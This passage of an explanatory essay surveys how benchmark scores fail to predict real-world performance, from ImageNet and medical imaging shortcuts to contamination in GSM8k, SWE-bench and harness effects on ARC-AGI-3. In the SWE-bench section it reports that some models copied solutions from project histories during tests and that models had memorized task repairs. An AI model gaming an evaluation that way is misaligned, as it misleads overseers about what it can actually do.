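Model B is more accurate overall, but A is the better choice for anyone whose pictures mostly have misleading backgrounds. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search shifted test sets for groups of pictures where higher accuracy on the original test set no longer predicts higher accuracy, and finds such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search like this can find some groups by luck, much as picking the best background for each ObjectNet class exaggerated the effect of backgrounds.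 But the pictures in each group had something recognisable in common, which supports the finding. The groups can also be large, and slides for a 2026 talk by Salaudeen, *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, show one that contains more than 70% of the chest X-rays from a new patient population.

### Whether progress on ImageNet carried over to other tasks

All these comparisons test a trained model on new pictures of the same classes. Researchers also want to know whether the designs that won on ImageNet were better in general or only on ImageNet. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested this by building a dataset of the same size that differed from ImageNet in almost everything else. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 examples each, but none of the classes are in ImageNet. The pictures come from a web crawl instead of mostly from Flickr, and a program chose them by comparing their captions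 with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

Researchers trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to a vision transformer and later networks. To avoid steering the results toward the known ranking, they fixed the rules for adjusting training settings in advance and gave every design the same budget. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A random order would match with a chance of 1 in 362,880.

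The nine designs had accuracies of about 40% to 60% on the new dataset, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the best design's accuracy was roughly 1.5 times AlexNet's on both. Across the designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet's had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were each a notable advance, which makes their ranking easier to reproduce than a ranking of designs with similar accuracy. When they trained the same designs on the much smaller CIFAR-10, several of the best scored too close together to rank. Still, the reproduced ranking is strong evidence that the main advances of the ImageNet years did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes, photographs or clean labels.

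In his slides, Salaudeen distinguishes judging a method from judging a single trained network. A test that is very different from the intended use can still show which of two methods is better, but a network's score can be badly misleading unless the test resembles that use.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt tested ImageNet-trained models on web pictures chosen by their captions alone and found significantly lower accuracy. They attribute the drop to how ImageNet's makers chose photographs. Workers who look at pictures to decide which ones show a teapot will favour typical teapots, while a caption search also finds unusual ones. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what conclusions test scores can support, the ranking of the models remained stable on these pictures too.

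Results on practical tasks were less encouraging. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt evaluated models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve real problems, such as classifying pictures from satellites or camera traps. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

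This is consistent with the ImageNot result, because ImageNot is as large as ImageNet and also consists of web pictures of things with ordinary names. Camera traps and satellites produce pictures that few people would post online, and the models in this study had learned from ImageNet before the researchers applied them to the new tasks. For some of those tasks, altering the training pictures to add variety improved results even when a better network design did not. A team with a camera-trap project may therefore gain more from working on its training data than from switching to the network with the highest ImageNet score.

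## Image classifiers in hospitals, at camera traps and across countries

Hospitals and ecologists seldom use an ImageNet classifier unchanged. They train a network on X-rays or pictures of animals, often starting with one already trained on ImageNet. Studies of these systems are therefore weak evidence about the ImageNet classifiers of 2015, but they test the more general assumption that a system's accuracy on held-out pictures from one place predicts its accuracy in another. The study of household objects at the end of this section is an exception, because it tested general-purpose commercial systems without modifying them.

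### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

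| Trained on X-rays from | New patients, same source | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five scores from other hospitals are lower, and three of the drops are too large to attribute to chance. The other two are hard to judge because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

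The largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, is not what it seems. On Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, the jointly trained model scored 0.805, and on NIH's alone it scored 0.733. So it did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals it had trained on. The misleading figure is the 0.931, which comes from mixing the two hospitals in one test. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test but only 20% of the other X-rays. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score about

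$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It used the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but it didn't need the token, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

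To test whether pneumonia models exploit this, the group built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
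| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Models that scored higher on held-out patients scored lower in Indiana. Each Indiana score has an uncertainty of about ±0.09, so the downward trend is only suggestive. The rise in the held-out scores is much more certain, but it brought no improvement at the new hospital.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner could help a network predict the diagnosis.

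The hospitals also differed in what they counted as pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels included cases where the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the labels rather than the images.

### COVID-19 models that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most had taken their positive and negative examples from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive ones from scientific papers and websites. They also built a fairer dataset from 97,866 positive and negative X-rays, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

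The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Training on the Spanish data did little to prevent this drop, perhaps because its negative X-rays came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, and the two groups were taken in different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual X-rays to find the cause. When they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame also raised the estimate. As a control, they swapped or moved random patches of the same size, which nearly always had a smaller effect. The edits show that the network used the markers and shoulder position in the images tested, but not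 how often these features determined its output.

The gap could have arisen because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish data were labelled from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs may have looked normal. To check, the group counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. Simpler networks had the same gap.

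A good score at a second hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts in these models either. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, even at new hospitals. If either is related to the disease at both hospitals, a model can pass the external test by using it.

Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. The networks showed that the diagnosis could be predicted from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular early dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was the source of the positive X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data, so passing a check for two shortcuts evidently doesn't rule out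 others.

### How often medical models lose accuracy

These two studies looked for failures where there was reason to expect them. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is a broader review of 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Of these, 81% did worse on the outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025). If changing hospitals made no difference, about half would have done worse by chance.

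Classifiers usually perform worse on external data, but most losses are moderate. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of methods in the field, could compare internal and external test results for 77 studies and found an average decrease of 6%, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Only 31% of the studies it reviewed included any external test, so it is unknown how the rest would have performed.

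Suleman and colleagues' review covers six studies from 2022 to 2025, in which AUC typically fell by about 0.03. An average like that can hide a serious failure. When tested on a group of older patients, one network for finding broken necks in CT scans kept its sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) at about 85%. But it raised false alarms for 30 of every 100 people without a fracture, up from six, which means its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The reviewers describe a sample of 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

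### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google trained a network to grade the damage from photographs of the back of the eye. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a fairly demanding test because the network had not trained on photographs from Thailand. It found 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's human graders found 74%. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

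However, all 25,326 photographs were gradable. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room they could darken properly for photography. Some rejected images had only a slight blur or a dark patch, and the nurses felt they could have read these themselves.

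Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean losing a day's work, so some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. The images also had to be uploaded to a server, and when one clinic's connection failed for two hours, the clinic screened about 100 people that day instead of 200. But the system could return a result within minutes, while patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

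Beede and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so their findings don't contradict the 97% figure, but that figure applies only to photographs the system accepts. If diseased eyes are as common among rejected photographs as among accepted ones, a system that finds 97% of cases in the accepted photographs finds only about 77% of all cases. Patients whose photographs are rejected have to make the trip to be diagnosed.

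*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected sight-threatening damage with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same images. It therefore kept its accuracy in working clinics. However, the clinics referred nearly a third of the patients, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as the disease itself, so the burden that Beede and colleagues had described remained.

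Models for eye photographs may transfer better than models for X-rays. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis on a different disease (age-related macular degeneration), found a sensitivity of 91% in studies with external validation and 90% in those without. This comparison is weaker evidence than testing one model in two places, because the two groups of studies used different models and patients.

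### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps offer a cleaner experiment than hospitals. A camera fixed to a tree takes a picture whenever something warm or moving passes, so no photographer chooses the angle, and the background stays nearly the same for months. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it to identify 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten of the locations, and tested it on pictures from those ten and nine others.

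| Pictures given to the network | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22.0 |
| Cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.4 |
| Cropped, counting a burst as correct if any frame is | 94.5% | 87.9% | 6.5 |

Errors more than doubled in every row. The region and the mix of species were much the same at both groups of cameras, so the likely causes are the surroundings, the light and the camera itself. Cropping halves the drop in percentage points, but that overstates its benefit. On the probit scale, which allows for scores near 100% tending to fall by fewer points, cropping reduces the gap by only about a sixth. The cropped images still include some of the local grass and lighting.

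Adding training pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new ones. With cropped images, using all the training pictures from each location instead of half raised it from 83.0% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needed about 20 times as many training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at a new camera as at a familiar one.

Performance dropped less at new cameras for detecting animals than for identifying their species. The average precision of a program that draws boxes around animals fell from about 77 to 71 at new cameras, and the difference nearly vanished when the program could use the most confident frame of each burst. An ecologist could therefore let such a program discard empty pictures at a new site while still checking the species by hand.

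*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) combined ten datasets from real applications into a standard set of tests for this kind of problem. (Some of the lines between old and new accuracy in the previous section come from these datasets.) The camera-trap dataset has 203,029 pictures of 182 species from 323 cameras around the world. At new cameras, ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but a score that gives each species equal weight, however rare, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100. Common animals and empty frames dominate the first figure, and rare species are often the ones ecologists most want to count. On Camelyon17's tissue images, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at the new hospital, although it varied a lot between training runs.

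Pictures from a camera the model was trained on also change over time. Beery and colleagues trained on even days and tested on odd ones, because splitting the pictures at a single date introduced changes in the vegetation and in the animals passing by. Their scores for cameras seen in training are therefore probably better than an ecologist would get the next season. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) studies this neglected problem by dividing each camera's pictures into successive intervals. The 32 cameras in one collection supplied between 1,763 and 15,134 pictures each, so many sites have little local data for correcting a model.

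*WildIng* (2026) tests models across continents, using a dataset from the African savanna with 46 classes and another from the deserts and woodland of the American Southwest with 16. Both the animals and the scenery differ between these regions, so a loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to the background than a loss between two cameras in the same region.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

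The Dollar Street collection contains photographs of everyday things in homes around the world and records each household's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems, from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on 20,455 of these photographs in 117 classes. People judged whether any of a system's top five answers was right, so a system did not have to give one exact name.

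On average, the systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. They were 15 to 20 points more accurate for the United States than for countries such as Somalia and Burkina Faso. These figures compare groups of homes. They don't measure how much accuracy fell between data like the training data and new data, because the companies did not disclose what they trained on. DeVries and colleagues attributed the gaps mainly to differences in how the same object looks, as when dish soap is a bar instead of a bottle, and in its surroundings. They also blamed the use of English search terms to collect training pictures, which favours countries where people use those terms.

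*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) examined the causes in more detail. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of each class and noted how they differed, for example in pose, size or style. Unusual textures, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were most strongly associated with the models' lower accuracy. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that texture plays a larger role in Dollar Street than it probably does in ObjectNet.

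Some of the gap may also come from how answers are scored. To score ImageNet classifiers on Dollar Street, researchers have to match its topics to ImageNet's classes. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matches "washing clothes" to "washing machine", "light sources" to "table lamp" and "roof" to "tile roof". A classifier that labels a thatched roof "thatch", which is a separate ImageNet class, is therefore marked wrong. Since poorer homes are less likely to have washing machines and tiled roofs, most such errors would be on photos of those homes. This objection doesn't apply to the 2019 study, whose human judges could accept any suitable name.

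*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) re-annotates images from Dollar Street, which labels a photograph of a straw mat "bed" because the family sleeps on it. The new annotations record both the function ("object used for sleeping") and the object (a straw mat). Researchers can then distinguish a model that failed to recognise the mat from one that recognised it but was marked wrong for not answering "bed".

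Classifiers of satellite pictures show a similar gap in accuracy between regions. In the *WILDS* dataset for classifying buildings and land use, networks trained on pictures from before 2013 were 53% accurate overall on pictures from 2016 onward, but only 32% accurate in Africa, the worst region. When the researchers included later pictures in a training set of the same size, accuracy in the worst region rose to about 49%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the training pictures rather than from African buildings being harder to recognise.

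### Images, populations and working conditions

Classifiers can lose accuracy in a new place for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. In the camera-trap experiment, the images changed while the animals stayed the same. The natural remedy is more varied training pictures, and a test on new locations will show whether they work, provided that the classifier can't rely on the same shortcut there.

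A changed population can make a system less useful even if the images look the same and the network performs exactly as before. Suppose a pneumonia model finds 95% of cases and correctly clears 70% of healthy people. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 62% of its alarms would be right. At Indiana's rate of 1.0%, the figure would be about 3%:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.342}{0.95 \times 0.342 + 0.30 \times 0.658} \approx 0.62 \qquad \frac{0.95 \times 0.010}{0.95 \times 0.010 + 0.30 \times 0.990} \approx 0.03$$

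The AUC would be the same at both hospitals, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. A hospital can foresee this problem from its own patient records and change the alarm threshold without retraining the network. Changing the threshold won't be enough if the new patients also have different forms of the disease, or if the model has been using the old hospital's disease rate as evidence.

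Working conditions are harder to foresee because they don't appear in labelled pictures. No collection of retinal photographs, however varied, would have included the failed internet connection or the patient who could not afford a day's travel. The Thai clinics also show that a more accurate model does not necessarily make a screening programme more successful. A less accurate model that accepted blurred pictures might have spared some patients the journey, but it would take a trial in the clinics to find out whether it would have served them better.

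## Language models on fresh and altered test sets

The classifiers in hospitals and at camera traps often lost accuracy because the new pictures differed from their training pictures. Language models, which learn to continue text and so can answer written questions, may have the opposite problem, because the test questions or their answers may already be in their training data. Developers train these models on text from all over the web, and most published test questions are on the web too. This overlap, called contamination, can raise a model's score without making it any better at new questions. Researchers have looked for contamination with methods already used in vision: new test sets built the same way as old ones, altered questions, and comparisons of many models.

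### New arithmetic problems in an old style

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024, the developers of the best models were reporting scores above 95%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked such scores with 1,205 new problems, which they call GSM1k. They name Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test as a major inspiration.

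Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the group discarded it if their answer differed. This removed a third of the 2,108 drafts. From the problems that passed a final audit, the group chose ones whose answers were about as large as GSM8k's, because earlier work had found that language models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

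Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new problems were harder. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones. With so few people, that difference is uncertain by roughly 0.8 problems either way, so the check would have missed a modest difference in difficulty. The group also tested two models whose training data predate GSM8k, and both models did about equally well on the old and new problems. But models that old solve few of these problems, so their accuracy could not have dropped much.

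Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 percentage points lower, but the drop varied by model family. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new ones.

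A small drop in one model means little. With about 1,200 problems on each side and accuracy near 80%, chance alone can separate the two scores by about 3 points. A drop throughout a family is more convincing, but it isn't conclusive by itself, because all the models answered the same problems and an unluckily hard selection would lower their scores together. The models that kept their accuracy make that explanation unlikely. They included weak models as well as strong ones, and harder problems should have lowered their scores too. (The trained people played the same part in the ImageNetV2 comparison.)

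This result is nearly the opposite of ImageNetV2's, where every model lost accuracy and the ranking barely changed. On GSM1k, many models kept their accuracy and the others lost different amounts, which could change the ranking.

Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

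### How much of the drop came from leaked questions

To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the text of the GSM8k test, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. For a problem with $c$ characters, split into pieces $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each piece after reading the ones before it. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

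The Llemma models were an exception, since they gave the test questions high probabilities but had almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and found a few GSM8k problems in it, so a little contamination need not inflate a score. Another exception was Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model that gave the questions fairly low probabilities but had one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training, which rewarded correct intermediate steps, passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting practice problems that resemble the test, or by saving several versions of a model during training and releasing the one with the best test score. Choosing a version by its test score is adaptive overfitting, which Recht and colleagues looked for in ImageNet classifiers but found little evidence of.

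The leading models may have kept their accuracy because their developers removed leaked questions more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic to answer without having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the training data of its largest model alone.

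School arithmetic soon became too easy to separate the best models. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which uses GSM1k, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6% in 2024, and five other models scored between 94.8% and 95.7%, each with a margin of error of about one point. Scale AI, where Zhang and colleagues had built the test, retired the leaderboard in January 2025, so it includes no models from 2025 or 2026. Its scores are also not evidence about contamination on the much harder tests that developers now report.

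### Changing the numbers in a question

An experimenter can also keep an old question and change its details, much as the texture studies kept a photograph and changed its surface. In one GSM8k problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the letter has five pages, the answer becomes 1,040. A model that had memorised "624" would now fail, but one that had memorised the chain of multiplications would still succeed, though it might fail on a problem with a different structure. GSM1k's problems are new, so a chain memorised from GSM8k doesn't help with them either. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the model must work out the price per share at which he would make $24 by selling them all (the answer is $44).

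*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes changing the numbers a general method. Each question becomes a small program that produces a new version, with different numbers, every time someone tests a model. Zhang and colleagues report that this method revealed signs of substantial contamination on MATH, a harder mathematics test, even among leading models. They also describe a proposal by Xu and colleagues (2024) to reword questions and check whether a model favours the original wording.

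The MATH result seems to conflict with GSM1k, where the leading models showed almost no drop. Both results can be right if memorization matters mainly on problems that a model can't reliably solve without it. In early 2024 the leading models had nearly mastered school arithmetic but not MATH. The altered numbers may also have made some problems harder, since models make more mistakes with large numbers. A test of this kind therefore needs answers of about the same size before and after the change.

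### Coding tests that reject correct answers

A computer program is harder to mark than an arithmetic answer, which is a single number. The leading programming tests have had problems with their answer keys as well as with contamination.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it has to change the code to address it. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden automated tests, including ones that came with the developers' own fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed the flawed ones.

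In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained. The company had asked at least six engineers to examine each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks demand details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
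| Checks demand features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the checks required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a program that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another, the original repair fixed three faults but the description covered only one, so models often fixed that one and failed the checks for the other two.

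The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks on which o3 had trouble, and faulty tasks should be far more common among those tasks than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If they were all impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The record when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2, however, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. One of them required adding a setting called "edit_only", although the description did not ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared around a certain version of the software. GPT-5.2 could have learned this from the published release notes.

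OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the programmers' repair or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the correct repairs and might have revealed them, so another model and then people checked the strongest examples. This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks, though it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure.

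Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The group previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI's count of 16.4% is higher even though its engineers never looked at the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

### Broken tasks that models passed

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Scale AI says that it contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and that the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences should discourage companies from training on the code. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

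OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the public tasks. Programs built on OpenAI's models then investigated each flagged task, and researchers made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so they may contain more faults.

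*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with checks so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass, which are faulty but not unsolvable. Without the tasks for which this was the main fault, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, closer to the post's estimate.

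Strict checks lower scores and lenient ones raise them, but these errors may not cancel out. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound if the lower count of broken tasks is right, and only 482 if the higher count is. At least 56 of the model's passes were therefore on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the higher count. Those passes could have come from lenient checks, correct guesses at unstated requirements, or memorization of the original repair. If the engineers' count is right, the model's accuracy on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

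A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting everything in a project's history that came after the original problem report.

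### One model scoring 62.7% and 99.9%

When Epoch AI upgraded its testing setup in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, although the tasks were the same. The setup, or harness, is the software that presents a task to a model, passes on the model's actions, and controls how much of the earlier work remains available to the model.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, has produced a more extreme case. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported one model's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one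 turn to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

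The two published records, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Higher effort made a big difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the other.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest parts of the conversation once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that these features can make a large difference.

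According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. Both scores are valid, but comparing one with the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

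The harness also affects the comparison with people. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer match. The human baseline is better than the one behind the 2015 ImageNet claims, because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public instead of one expert. However, it uses the median number of actions among those who finished each level, which leaves out anyone who gave up. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

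### Whether the order of models holds

Even if absolute scores are this unreliable, the ranking of models might still be useful, as it was for image classifiers. Hardt argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that benchmarks should never have worked by the standards of statistics, because researchers put the test sets online and used them thousands of times. They worked anyway because the order of the models carried over to other data. Designers often tried ideas on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 before moving to ImageNet, and the designs that do better on one dataset mostly do better on the other. Models ranked in the same order even on ImageNot, which has different classes and noisy labels.

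Most ImageNet classifiers in those comparisons had trained on the same photographs, so a difference in score reflected the design of the network or how it was trained. Comparisons of language models lack this control because developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret. One model may have trained on thousands of questions like those in a test while another has seen hardly any. Hardt compares them to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam. Cramming can put the weaker student ahead without any leaked questions, and it isn't necessarily cheating.

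A second difficulty is that the order of two language models can depend on which other models are ranked with them, because people now combine many tests into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and loses to it on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two models that are worse than both on the first two tests but come between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that test, so its average rank becomes 2. B's is still 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt says that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in the same way, and that combined rankings are more sensitive when the tests are more varied.

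### Giving every model the same practice

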